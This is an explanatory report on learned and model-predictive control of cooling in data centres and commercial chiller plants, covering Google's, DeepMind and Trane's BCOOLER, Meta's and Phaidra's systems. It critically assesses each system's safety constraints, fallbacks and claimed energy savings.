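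Google limited the software to a narrow range of settings to put safety and reliability first. Gamble and Gao acknowledged that this reduced the savings, and said that Google would widen the range as the technology matured. A wider range can include better settings, but it also includes ones that are rare in the records, so monitoring and fallback matter more as the range grows.

### A simpler controller learns in three hours

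Another Google team tested a separate system on the server floor. It controlled the fan speed and water valve of dozens of air handlers, the machines that blow the servers' hot air across chilled-water coils. Lazic, Lu and colleagues described the work in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018.

Each air handler already had its own hand-tuned feedback controller. Because the controllers worked independently, some air handlers could do very little while others ran at full capacity, and another layer of software had to rebalance them. The controllers also regulated the temperature of the air leaving each air handler, which is easier to control than the temperature in the aisle where the servers draw in air.

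Lazic and colleagues started with a model that predicted nothing would change, regardless of what the controller did. For three hours the software varied the fans and valves at random to learn their effects. It could change each setting only by a small step every thirty seconds, and only within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. If a fan's range ended at 80% and a random step would take it from 78% to 82%, the software set it to 80%.

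The software learned a linear model from these data, which predicts each temperature and pressure as a weighted sum of measurements and commands from the previous two and a half minutes. Each prediction used only data from nearby machines and sensors. The server floor repeats the same layout many times, so the model could use the same weights in many places, which greatly reduced the amount of data needed. Setting up the controls for a new server floor usually took weeks.

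The software then used model predictive control, making a new plan every thirty seconds that set roughly 1,200 values across all the air handlers. Each plan aimed to minimise fan and water use plus penalties for missing the target temperature and pressure. Fan speeds, valve positions and the amount they could change in one step had strict limits. Temperature and pressure had only the penalties, so the controller could accept a small deviation to reduce fan and water use.

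To see whether the exploration was worthwhile, the team compared this model with one trained on a week of records from the old controllers, which was 56 times as much data. Each model controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. In periods when temperature and pressure were close to target, the average cost was about 7% lower with the model trained on three hours of exploration. The week of records again contained too little variety.

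The team also compared one day of MPC with a week of the existing controllers, giving both the same targets. The table shows the average cost in arbitrary units, again counting only periods close to target.

| Entering water | Server load, share of maximum | Existing controllers | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
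| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 |

MPC's cost was higher when the water was cool and the load was low, and much lower at high load. Overall it was 18% lower, but this cost was the formula that the software minimised, which is only a proxy for money. In dollars, MPC saved 6%. A version that controlled the aisle temperature directly saved about 9%, the saving that Lazic and colleagues put forward as possible. They attributed it partly to coordinating all the machines and partly to running at slightly higher temperatures and pressures, which were closer to the limits.

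These results come from a live system, and Lazic and colleagues described their method far more fully than Gamble and Gao did. But the test was short, comparing one day with a week, and the comparison left out about a quarter of the data because conditions were too far from target. Lazic and colleagues wrote that they would need longer experiments to measure the savings precisely.

### Whether the 2018 controller used reinforcement learning

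Gamble and Gao did not call their system reinforcement learning (RL). In his 2026 survey, Rawat declined to count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. Yet the same part of the survey refers to "earlier reinforcement learning" for cooling at Google.

The best evidence that the 2018 system used reinforcement learning (RL) comes from Luo and colleagues, a team that included DeepMind and Google staff. They described their "core RL algorithm" as similar to the one in the 2018 system. Their algorithm learned to predict the energy use that would follow each action, chose among the allowed actions and retrained every day on the results. They listed some differences, mainly that their plants had more chillers to coordinate and a less stable demand for cooling, but none of these would mean that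 the earlier system wasn't RL.

Gamble and Gao's description also fits RL. Their networks predicted how actions would affect future energy use, the software acted on those predictions, and the training data grew while it was in control. Gamble and Gao did not mention planning a sequence of actions, which is central to MPC. They also did not say how far ahead the networks predicted energy use or how much of the new training data came from the software's own decisions. RL is a reasonable description of the 2018 controller, but the evidence for it is mostly a comparison that DeepMind and Google staff made four years later.

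Researchers at the time used the term "reinforcement learning" (RL) loosely. Dalal and colleagues cited Google's 2016 advisory software as an example of RL reaching industry. Lazic and colleagues described their own controller as both model predictive control and model-based RL, because it learned its model by trying actions and then used that model to plan.

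## Learned control of chillers in two commercial buildings, 2021 to 2022

DeepMind and Google next tried the method outside Google's own buildings. They worked with Trane, an equipment maker that also supplies control systems for large buildings, to test a new version on two working chiller plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo and colleagues, who come from all three companies, published the results in November 2022 with a long account of what went wrong. Their record is far fuller than Gamble and Gao's of the 2018 data-centre system.

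### The control problem

Every five minutes the software, called BCOOLER, took in 50 measurements, including water temperatures, flow rates and which machines were running. The team had picked these from the 176 available. BCOOLER then chose twelve settings, which at one site had these ranges:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature, for each of three chillers | 40 to 52°F |
| Chillers running with their compressors on | 0 to 3 |
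| Chillers in free cooling (compressors off, cold weather only) | 0 to 3 |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52°F |
| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Tower water temperature | 40 to 100°F |
| Condenser water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Condenser water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Chilled-water pressure difference | 12.5 to 20 psi |

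The reward for each step was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. In outline, the problem was:

**maximise the expected total of r, subject to x ≤ a ≤ y and c(s) ≤ u**

Here r is the reward at each step, a is the list of settings, and the action constraints are the bounds x and y on those settings. The last term contains the observation constraints. In it, s is the series of readings a sensor will give over the next few minutes, and c picks out one reading, such as the highest, which must not exceed u.

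The MPC system on Google's server floor had treated its temperature limits as penalties to weigh against energy use. Luo and colleagues considered doing the same, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values. They kept the limits as constraints and accepted that BCOOLER would meet the observation constraints only if its predictions were right.

### Predicting, filtering and choosing

BCOOLER used ten neural networks with the same structure, each with different random starting weights and its data in a different order. Each network took the 50 measurements and a candidate set of twelve settings, and predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. For each of the 24 observation constraints, it also predicted the highest or lowest reading that a particular sensor would reach in that time. The networks learned from records of power and sensor readings in the 15 minutes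 after each past action, and the team retrained them every day.

Fifteen minutes is only three steps, a short horizon for reinforcement learning. A plant can save energy for fifteen minutes by letting its water warm up, then use more energy to cool it again, and these networks would not count that later use. BCOOLER therefore minimised a proxy for the day's energy use, and the limits on water temperature restricted how far the proxy could differ from the day's total. Luo and colleagues chose a fixed horizon partly because facility managers found it easier to understand than the usual practice of giving later rewards less weight.

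BCOOLER then listed candidate actions. Seven of the twelve settings were continuous, and even with only four values for each of those, combining them with every value of the other five would give about seven million combinations. BCOOLER instead built its candidates one setting at a time and dropped any partial combination that broke an action constraint, which left about 100,000. Most of these were close to the current settings, for fine adjustment, and a few were further away. BCOOLER had about a minute to score them all.

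It first removed candidates that might break an observation constraint. If μ is the average of the ten networks' predictions for a sensor and σ is their spread (the standard deviation), a candidate stayed in only if

**μ + ασ ≤ u**

BCOOLER then scored the remaining actions on predicted power, using the same cautious and exploratory methods as DeepMind's earlier patent. In 95% of steps, it added α times the spread (α was 1 in the trials) to the predicted power and took the action with the lowest score. In the other 5%, about 14 times a day, it subtracted the spread and chose an action at random, favouring those with better scores.

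In the following example, with invented numbers, the water must stay at or below 45°F and the multiplier is 1.

| Action | Predicted power | Highest predicted temperature | Temperature plus spread | Power plus spread | Power minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 290 ± 10 kW | 44.5 ± 1.0°F | 45.5°F | rejected | rejected |
| B | 320 ± 5 kW | 43.5 ± 0.5°F | 44.0°F | 325 kW | 315 kW |
| C | 310 ± 30 kW | 43.0 ± 0.5°F | 43.5°F | 340 kW | 280 kW |

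A would use the least power, and its average predicted temperature is within the limit, but the networks' temperature predictions vary too much, so BCOOLER rejects it. B has the best cautious score and C has the best exploratory score. With the scores in kilowatts and the published setting for the random draw, BCOOLER would choose C in about 59% of exploratory draws. It excludes A in both cases because exploration can risk higher energy use but must still keep predictions within the limits.

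A multiplier of 1 leaves a thin margin. If prediction errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the spread, an action that only just passed the test would break its limit about one time in six. A program that minimises energy use will often pick actions close to a limit.

### Alternating days

A hot or busy day raises energy use whichever controller is running. Aswani, Master and colleagues pointed out in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* that changes in weather and occupancy make it impossible to test two controllers under equivalent conditions, whether the test lasts hours or weeks.

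Luo and colleagues dealt with this by switching between BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller every day, for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once every two weeks. They discarded data from the first two hours after each switch, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

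Another invented example shows why the sorting matters. Suppose each controller ran for 100 hours, but BCOOLER happened to get more of the hot ones:

| | Rules | BCOOLER |
|---|---|---|
| Cool hours, light load | 460 kW for 60 hours | 400 kW for 40 hours |
| Hot hours, heavy load | 980 kW for 40 hours | 950 kW for 60 hours |
| Plain average | 668 kW | 730 kW |

The plain averages make BCOOLER look 9% worse, although it used less power in both kinds of weather. It saved 13% in cooler weather and 3% in hot weather, which average to 8%. Measured in energy, the saving is nearer 6%, because power use is about twice as high in hot hours. Luo and colleagues do not say whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts.

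BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than rule-based control at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. The rules were better than usual because the team had them retuned while preparing the plants for the trial. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more at an average plant. That is probably right, but an owner could get part of that extra saving just by retuning the rules.

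### How far to trust 9% and 13%

This was a good test by the standards of the field. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on live trials in buildings and judged that 71% used methods that could give unreliable estimates of savings. They trusted trials that measured the old controller's performance instead of simulating it, covered all or most of a building, and lasted at least a week. Luo and colleagues measured both controllers on a complete chiller plant for months. The commercial trials that met the review's criteria saved an average of 15% of energy, weighted by trial length, so BCOOLER's results are typical of a well-run trial.

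Measuring the whole plant matters because heat moves between rooms. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a building in which new software heats one quarter of the floor and the old controller heats the rest. The software lets its zone run cooler and appears to save 18%. But that zone draws heat from the rest of the building, which then needs more heating, so the whole building saves only about 1.5%.

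BCOOLER's plant meters would record most effects of this kind, but they don't measure the fans that blow air around the building. If BCOOLER sent out warmer water, those fans might have to move more air to provide the same cooling. Neither the reward nor the reported savings would include the extra electricity.

Heat stored in walls and floors could also have biased the comparison. A controller that lets a building warm up slightly can leave the next controller to remove the heat. If BCOOLER did this, daily switching would make it look more efficient than it was and the rules less efficient. Khabbazi and colleagues say such effects can last a few days, much longer than the two hours of data that Luo and colleagues discarded. Both controllers worked within the same limits, which should keep the error small, but nobody measured it.

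The trials may also have been too short for precise figures. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tested a similar method, in which the controller is chosen at random each day. It used two years of hourly data from 639 buildings and a simulated change to the water temperature. The random method was more accurate than a before-and-after comparison and typically needed 36 weeks instead of 104, but 13 weeks is still short by comparison. One of BCOOLER's trials ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021, with a pause in August, so it included no winter. Luo and colleagues give no margin of error for either result. This is common, as Khabbazi and colleagues found one in only 9% of papers.

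### Where the savings shrank

BCOOLER saved the most energy when the weather was cool and the load was light. Its advantage over rule-based control shrank on hot days with heavy loads but did not disappear. Luo and colleagues suggest that when all the chillers and towers are running near full capacity, the software has few choices and cannot save much by shifting work from one to another.

The cumulative saving also grew during the trial. More training data could explain this, but the team was fixing software at the same time, and autumn brought weather that suited BCOOLER. The results don't show how much each of these contributed. Google's 2018 graph of rising savings had the same problem.

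A more easily identified source of savings was the tower water, which BCOOLER often made colder than the rules did. This used more fan power but saved more in the chillers. The team checked this by comparing moments with similar weather, load and number of running chillers. In those conditions the rules always chose the same tower setpoint, while BCOOLER varied it, usually downwards, and lower setpoints went with lower total power. A better rule might have captured some of this saving too, but the trial did not compare BCOOLER with one, or with MPC.

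The team also did not run ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to measure its contribution. Each altered version would have needed weeks of testing on the plant in a full range of weather, and the trials were too short for that. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the 9% and 13% energy savings came from the neural networks, the exploration or the rules that engineers added by hand.

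### Limits nobody had written down

The final set had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations, which the team had to write specially for BCOOLER with Trane and the facility managers. The managers could recognise a problem when they looked at a plant, but they had never needed to list every possible problem in advance in mathematical form.

Some limits were complicated even once someone had worked them out. One had this form:

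**t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))**

Luo and colleagues say only that t is a temperature and that the other symbols are a mixture of sensor readings and values chosen by managers, which may change over time. The formula appears to describe a target that changes linearly with conditions and stays constant at each end of the range. For example, if o is the outdoor temperature, the target for the water might fall from 48°F on a 60°F day to 42°F on an 80°F day, with a limit three degrees above the target but never above 50°F. At 70°F outdoors, the target would be 45°F and the limit 48°F. At 90°F, the target would stay at 42°F and the limit would be 45°F. An operator who knows the plant may remember this rule as "a few degrees over setpoint is fine".

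Individually reasonable constraints could also conflict. In a hypothetical plant with two pumps, each running chiller needs at least 1,500 gallons of condenser water a minute, each pump can deliver at most 2,800, and a pump that stops must stay off for 15 minutes. If one pump has just stopped while two chillers are running, the chillers need at least 3,000 gallons a minute but the other pump can supply only 2,800. If the chillers are not yet allowed to stop either, the controller has no permitted action.

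This example is invented, but BCOOLER did sometimes have no action that satisfied every constraint. It then gave control back to the rules, and engineers traced which constraints conflicted. They found other limits that were too strict by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rules. Several times, the rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if allowed, so the team and Trane relaxed the limit.

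Loosening a limit this way was reasonable because the old controller had always run the plant outside it. But the limits changed during the project, and some of the people who changed them wanted larger savings. The project therefore depended heavily on the managers and Trane, who knew which limits the plant needed.

Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that BCOOLER saved energy "while satisfying system constraints", but in the trial for which they show results, it met the observation constraints only most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The similar rate is reassuring, but it does not show how far readings went over the limits or for how long. The claim that occupants stayed just as comfortable is based on the same limits, not on asking the occupants.

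The building's control system could also check and alter a command before it reached the equipment. If BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the allowed amount, rule-based control took over automatically, and staff on either side could switch BCOOLER off by hand, much as in the 2018 data-centre system.

### Drifting sensors

The plants kept changing. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it is the same water that flows through the shared supply pipe, so the temperature sensors at both points should give nearly the same reading. Luo and colleagues plotted the two sets of readings against each other and found that they often differed. At one point somebody recalibrated the chiller sensors, and the readings jumped.

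Daily retraining helped BCOOLER adjust to slow drift, so it could learn that a setpoint of 47°F on one chiller gave 45°F at the master sensor. A sudden correction is harder to adjust to. If a technician fixed that chiller's sensor overnight, the same setpoint would produce 47°F water, two degrees over the limit. All ten networks had learned from the old readings, so their predictions might agree and still be wrong. A single retraining might not correct them, because one day of new data is only about 3% of a month's records. The plant would then depend on the automatic return to rule-based control.

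Some sensors were stuck on one value or gave physically impossible readings, and some reported in different units from the constants in the constraints. BCOOLER could fill short gaps in the data with a recent reading. Engineers found other problems only by watching BCOOLER closely, or after the plant had already switched back to rule-based control. They turned the first site's faults into a checklist, which made the second site much quicker to prepare.

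### Networks that ignored the settings

The networks had a more basic fault at first. After training on less than a year of the old controller's records, they predicted energy use accurately, but their predictions often did not change when the settings did.

To catch this, the team adapted the unit test from software engineering, which checks one small piece of behaviour at a time. They changed one setting in a recorded moment, kept everything else fixed and checked how the model's prediction changed. They took the correct answers from plant records and cooling experts. In mild weather, for example, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. In early versions of the model, changing the number of chillers did not change the prediction.

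The team wrote tests for a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into a single score. They relied mainly on this score, rather than the usual prediction error, to decide whether to deploy a new model. The tests would have penalised a network for finding a real relationship that the experts and the records had both missed, but they caught a fault that prediction error had not revealed.

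Two changes fixed most of the problem. In one, engineers limited the inputs for each group of predictions to the settings and measurements likely to affect it. A prediction of water flow might need little beyond the flow setpoint and a few nearby sensors. This sometimes increased the average error, which the team accepted to get a model that responded to its settings.

The model still could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, although these pumps draw a lot of power. So the team stopped training on the old rule-based controller's records, which were about ten times as plentiful, and used only data from days when BCOOLER controlled the chillers. The old controller had probably changed several settings together so consistently that the networks could not separate their effects, whereas BCOOLER had varied them more freely. Lazic and colleagues had found much the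 same on Google's server floor.

BCOOLER produced fewer than 300 records of its own data a day, and managers expected it to match the rules within a few weeks. Other teams had got round this shortage of data by training their software in a simulator before using it in a building, as happened in every RL field study that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed. Luo and colleagues did not have an accurate simulator of their plants, so BCOOLER had to learn on the equipment it was running.

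### A rule for the number of chillers

The team stopped BCOOLER's networks from deciding how many chillers to run, which is one of the most important decisions in a plant. To avoid wear, a chiller could switch on or off no more than once every two hours. Turning one off therefore required predicting whether the others could carry the load for the next two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

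Engineers instead used expert advice and past data to write rules for how many chillers to run. At each step, these rules set the number of chillers first, and the learned part of the system then chose the remaining settings. Deciding the order in which the chillers take turns was harder still, because the plant has to even out their running hours over several weeks. The team left that decision out of the trial.

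*Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tries to replace hand-written rules with two levels of learning, one for slow decisions and one for fast ones. The two-level software did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on a task with competing goals over a long period. The paper presents this result as a promising sign for real plants.

BCOOLER needed a great deal of engineering at each site. Luo and colleagues concluded that no off-the-shelf RL algorithm could be plugged in, and that wide use would require a way to add buildings with less work on each. Their paper, which has 36 authors for work on two plants, does not give the project's cost. Such omissions are normal in the field. Only 13 of the 104 papers in Khabbazi and colleagues' review discuss what it takes to install or maintain such a system. Rawat counts BCOOLER as two live experiments,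 not a lasting rollout. Trane's later pilots at Amazon's grocery warehouses, described in ESG Post's *AI pilot cuts energy use 15% at AWS sites*, used different software, from BrainBox AI.

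## Cooling control in other data centres, 2018 to 2026

Many researchers worked on learned cooling control after 2016, but most tested it only in simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from working sites. Some live results have come from outside Google. Meta described a pilot in *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in a commercial data centre in China. Phaidra (2026) announced results from halls of liquid-cooled AI chips. Its founders had worked on Google's system at DeepMind, according to Data Center Dynamics' *STT GDC to pilot Phaidra's AI data center cooling control system*.

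In all these cases the software controlled the cooling directly, and its developers reported the results. The PID controllers in the table are the standard industrial feedback loops.

| | Meta | Zhan and colleagues | Phaidra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sets | Airflow into the building | Fan speed and water valve of each air unit | Coolant settings |
| Training | Simulator | Past records | Simulator, then live operation |
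| Baseline | Building system's own airflow setting | Default PID controllers | Tuned PID controllers |
| Fallback | None described | None described | Local rule-based control |
| Claimed result | 20% less supply-fan energy, 4% less water | 14 to 21% less energy in the air units | 75 to 80% less temperature overshoot |

### Less air in Meta's halls

In 2024 most of Meta's data centres cooled their servers with outdoor air. Fans push the air through the building, and a mist of water cools it on hot days or moistens it on dry ones. Meta allows supply air of 65 to 85°F and 13 to 80% relative humidity. With those limits fixed, the most useful thing to optimise is the airflow, which determines the fans' energy use and, in hot or dry weather, the water use. The buildings' ordinary software used a simple rule to calculate the airflow from a few readings.

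Meta (2022) considered experiments on a live data centre risky, since one miscalculation could cause a loss of power. Its engineers instead built a simulator from data on the building's geometry, materials and equipment, together with equations for how heat moves through it. Training starts from conditions recorded at the site at a past moment. The software tries different airflows in the simulator, keeps the ones with the best results and trains a neural network to choose them. Engineers can also simulate weather the site has never had, or prepare a controller for a building that has just opened.

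The network began setting the airflow at one of Meta's regions in 2021. Meta reported that over the next couple of years the supply fans used 20% less energy and the site used 4% less water. Because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, a 20% saving needs only about 7% less air. Meta's published example appears to compare a week of the new airflow with the airflow the old rule would have set at the same moments. This largely removes the effect of the weather, but the old rule's airflow was calculated rather than measured. Meta did not give the fans' share of the site's energy, so the effect on PUE is unknown. In 2024 Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centres.

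### Learning only from past records

Zhan and colleagues worked with two server rooms at the Chinese data centre. The rooms run a large video-sharing website, and each has 10 or 11 air units, much like the air handlers on Google's server floor. The team had no simulator, but it had 15 to 20 months of records, taken every five minutes while PID controllers ran the units. It used offline reinforcement learning, in which the software learns from a fixed set of records and tries no new actions until engineers put it in control.

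Leaving out a constant and a term for the temperature of the air leaving each unit, the reward was:

**r = −β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) − β₃ Σ v**

Here f is a fan's speed, v is a valve's opening, T is a cold-aisle temperature and the β values are weights. The cube reflects the fans' power use. The middle term is a penalty that grows as an aisle approaches and passes 25°C. With temperatures in degrees, the penalty is 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. Because it rises smoothly, the formula allows 25.5°C if the fan savings are large enough. BCOOLER instead rejected actions it predicted would break a limit. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty may not be enough to ensure safety in some conditions.

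Offline learning is prone to overrating actions that the records do not contain, because the software cannot test them. Zhan and colleagues therefore trained their controller π to maximise:

**λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − m**

Q is the estimated long-run reward for taking the controller's action in state s, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. The second term penalises distance from a, the action in the records. The last term, m, comes from a model of the room that predicts both forwards and backwards in time. If the forward model predicts that an aisle will warm by 0.5°C, the backward model, starting from the warmer aisle, should predict a fall of 0.5°C. If it predicts a fall of only 0.3°C, the mismatch counts against the action, because the model is probably unreliable in that situation. The model also links each sensor to its neighbours and to nearby air units, so it does not have to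 learn the room's layout from scratch.

The site's operator limited the risk by letting the software control only four air units in each room at first, then six, then all of them. The table shows the air units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use during the 2024 tests.

| | Old controllers | Software on 4 units | Software on 6 units | Software on all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
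| Room A | 4.3 to 4.4% | 3.6 to 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Room B | 6.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| When | Early May | Early May | Late September | Late October to November |
| Length | 6.5 to 7.5 hours a day, 2 days | 6.5 to 7.5 hours a day, 3 days | 6 days | 1 to 2 days |

The claimed 14 to 21% is the reduction in these percentages. It amounts to about 1% of the energy the servers use, and it excludes the chillers, pumps and cooling towers. The largest savings also come from comparing a day or two in autumn with two part-days in May. In a better test, the software controlled four units for two weeks, and then the old controllers ran them for two weeks. The units used less energy under the software at every level of server load, though Zhan and colleagues did not give an overall percentage.

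The software tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could shift work to the chiller plant. In two before-and-after checks, the temperature of the chilled water and the speed of its pumps hardly changed, so a large shift is unlikely. However, the researchers did not report the chillers' power.

Zhan and colleagues recorded no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation, which is encouraging but does not rule out rare failures. If violations happened at random at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of about one a month.

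### A simulator or a logbook

A simulator can show what happens at settings the plant has never used, including dangerous ones, but the controller also learns the simulator's mistakes. Zhan and colleagues argued that these mistakes make simulator-trained controllers hardly usable in real data centres, and that earlier RL studies of data-centre cooling had stayed in simulation. But Meta's simulator-trained system had already been running for about three years, which suggests that a simulator can be good enough when the software sets only one number within fixed limits.

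Records of past operation come from the real plant but cover few settings, which had led BCOOLER's early networks to ignore the controller's actions. The Chinese team partly avoided this problem by including fan speed directly in the reward formula, so the software did not need to learn from the records that slower fans save energy. It still had to learn how slower fans would affect the temperature.

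None of these studies compared a controller trained in a simulator with one trained on records in the same plant. Zhan and colleagues came closest, testing several algorithms in a small room with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. Two of the algorithms saved energy but let the cold aisle get too warm. One of these, from *Transforming Cooling Optimization for Green Data Center via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), was designed to learn by interacting with a simulator. Zhan and colleagues had no reliable simulator of the room, so they trained it on records instead. The result shows that this algorithm performs poorly when trained only on records, but not how it would have performed with a good simulator.

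### Savings in simulated plants

The 2017 algorithm saved 11% of cooling costs in a simulation and an estimated 15% on recorded data from a supercomputing centre in Singapore. Its developers could not test it on a real data centre. Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues at IBM reported a 22% saving in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018). They compared their software with the controller built into EnergyPlus, an open-source building simulator, in a model of a data centre with two server rooms. The comparison is useful for testing algorithms, but no operator had tuned that controller for a real site.

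A weak baseline can account for much of a simulated saving. *Optimal Control of a Data Center Chilled Water Plant with Deep Q-Network* (Zhang, Lin and Yang, 2025) reported a 15.4% saving over a month in a plant modelled using data from a real one. The baseline always ran the condenser-water pumps and tower fans at 50 Hz, the top of the allowed range. In the cooling-tower example at the start, slowing the fans from full speed to the best setting saved 7% without any learning.

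Zhang and colleagues' software needed very little of what makes reinforcement learning distinctive. Its only inputs were the wet-bulb temperature and the cooling load, it chose among 81 combinations of pump and fan speed, and it gave the next hour's reward 1% of the weight of the present one. A table of the best settings for each condition would do nearly the same job. The software saved 15.4% after 119 runs through the same month it was tested on. Model predictive control, using the simulated plant's own equations, saved slightly more, at 15.9%. Zhang and colleagues give the plant's monthly energy consumption as 814.7 kWh, which its chilled-water pumps alone would use in 18 hours. The units are probably wrong, though this need not affect the percentages.

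Researchers seldom compare learned controllers with simpler optimisers in live plants. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that research on data-centre cooling has largely omitted gradient-based optimisation, a standard engineering method that repeatedly adjusts settings in the direction that reduces energy use. New simulated results keep appearing. In *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers*, Tkacik (2026) described Penn State software that learns in a virtual data centre and accounts for weather and electricity prices.

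### Halls where heat arrives in seconds

In AI training, thousands of chips start and stop together, and Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) describes racks going from 20% to 100% of their power almost instantly. Zhan and colleagues' controller would be too slow for this. It acts every five minutes and averages each command with the previous four, so a sudden change in its decision takes 20 minutes to reach the equipment in full.

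In many of these halls, liquid carries heat away from the chips to a coolant distribution unit, which passes it to the building's water system. A PID controller on this unit reacts when the coolant warms. By then, according to Phaidra, three to five minutes may have passed, and the chips may slow down to prevent damage. Operators often keep the coolant colder than necessary as a precaution, which wastes energy.

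Phaidra's software watches the racks' electrical power, which rises before the coolant warms, and adjusts the distribution unit in advance. Phaidra tested it on live clusters against tuned PID controllers, working with the cloud company CoreWeave and the chip maker NVIDIA. It reported that temperature overshoots were 75 to 80% smaller and that the response delay fell from minutes to under ten seconds. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* reports that overshoots fell from 5–6°C to about 1°C. Phaidra's account of a 100 MW cluster reports a drop from 3–5°C to less than 0.5°C.

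These effects are large, and a comparison on live equipment is the right kind of test. But the software had two advantages over the PID controllers, as it could learn and it received the racks' power readings. Phaidra's comparison does not separate the benefits of the two. Suppose a rack's power jumps from 40 to 120 kW and water must carry the heat away while warming by 10°C. The required flow in litres a second is the power in kilowatts divided by 4.18 times the temperature rise, so it increases from 0.96 to 2.87 litres a second. A fixed rule could use the power reading as an early signal and make that adjustment without machine learning.

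The software learns in a simulator first and continues learning while it controls the cluster. Phaidra, Jim Gao's company, described the protections for its control systems in *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024). They resemble Google's safeguards from 2018, with added checks for drifting sensors and wrongly entered limits. Phaidra starts with tighter limits than the plant needs and loosens them as operators gain confidence. The company wrote that much of the savings comes from making the same decisions as human operators, but at the right moment and more consistently.

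Evidence for Phaidra's energy savings is weaker than for its temperature control. STT GDC's *ST Telemedia Global Data Centres Collaborates with Phaidra* (2024) announced a pilot in Singapore and forecast savings of 10%, rising to as much as 30%. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* claims a measured 30% cut in cooling costs but does not name the site or the baseline. Prism, one of the company's newer products, works in advisory mode. Aligned Data Centers adopted it in September 2026 and uses it to help operators notice and diagnose problems.

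### Failures the public might not hear about

Meta, Zhan and colleagues, and Phaidra do not describe any cooling failure caused by their software. But developers are unlikely to mention one in their own accounts, and most failures would be hard to see from outside. If an aisle gets a few degrees too warm and the old controller takes over, customers notice nothing and only the operator has the records. Even an outage large enough to make the news might be reported as a chiller fault when a poor choice of settings had left too few chillers running. To judge the risk, outsiders would need to know how many hours the systems ran under learned control, how often a limit was broken and how often the fallback took over. Zhan and colleagues published the first two for their tests. Google, Meta and Phaidra have published none of these counts for their fleets.

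### Google's fleet and its electricity use

A saving at one site should eventually show up in a company's average if the software is widely used. The 40% cut in cooling energy reported for DeepMind's software came from one site, though Data Centre Magazine (2026) attributed it to Google's entire global fleet. Google has published its fleet's average PUE since 2008, and most of the improvement came before machine learning, with the average at about 1.12 by 2013. Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* later gave 1.10, and Google reports an average of 1.09 for 2025. In 2026, Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gave 1.09 for the latest twelve months and 1.08 for the latest quarter.

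The fall in PUE from 1.12 to 1.09 cut overhead by a quarter. This is compatible with Google's claims, since the 15% cut in overhead that Evans and Gao reported at their test site would take 1.12 to about 1.10. But the average would also fall to 1.09 with no change in control if half the fleet's computing stayed in old buildings at 1.12 and the other half moved into new ones at 1.06. Google does not publish separate figures for sites with and without the software, and it rounds PUE to the nearest 0.01, which is nearly as large as the saving in question.

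Water use and hardware also affect cooling efficiency. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which compares large operators, points out that evaporating more water on site can often lower PUE. Newer chips can also tolerate warmer coolant, and NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* attributes the efficiency of the company's latest servers to their coolant limit of 45°C.

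Google's electricity use has grown by far more than the improvement in PUE has saved, whatever caused that improvement. Its data centres used 42 TWh in 2025, 38.4% more than in 2024 and over twice as much as in 2022, according to S&P Global (2026). With a PUE of 1.12 instead of 1.09, the same computing would have needed about 1.2 TWh more. Consumption rose by nearly 12 TWh in 2025, so twelve years of efficiency gains offset about five weeks of that year's growth. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that the company's water use and greenhouse gas emissions also reached record levels.

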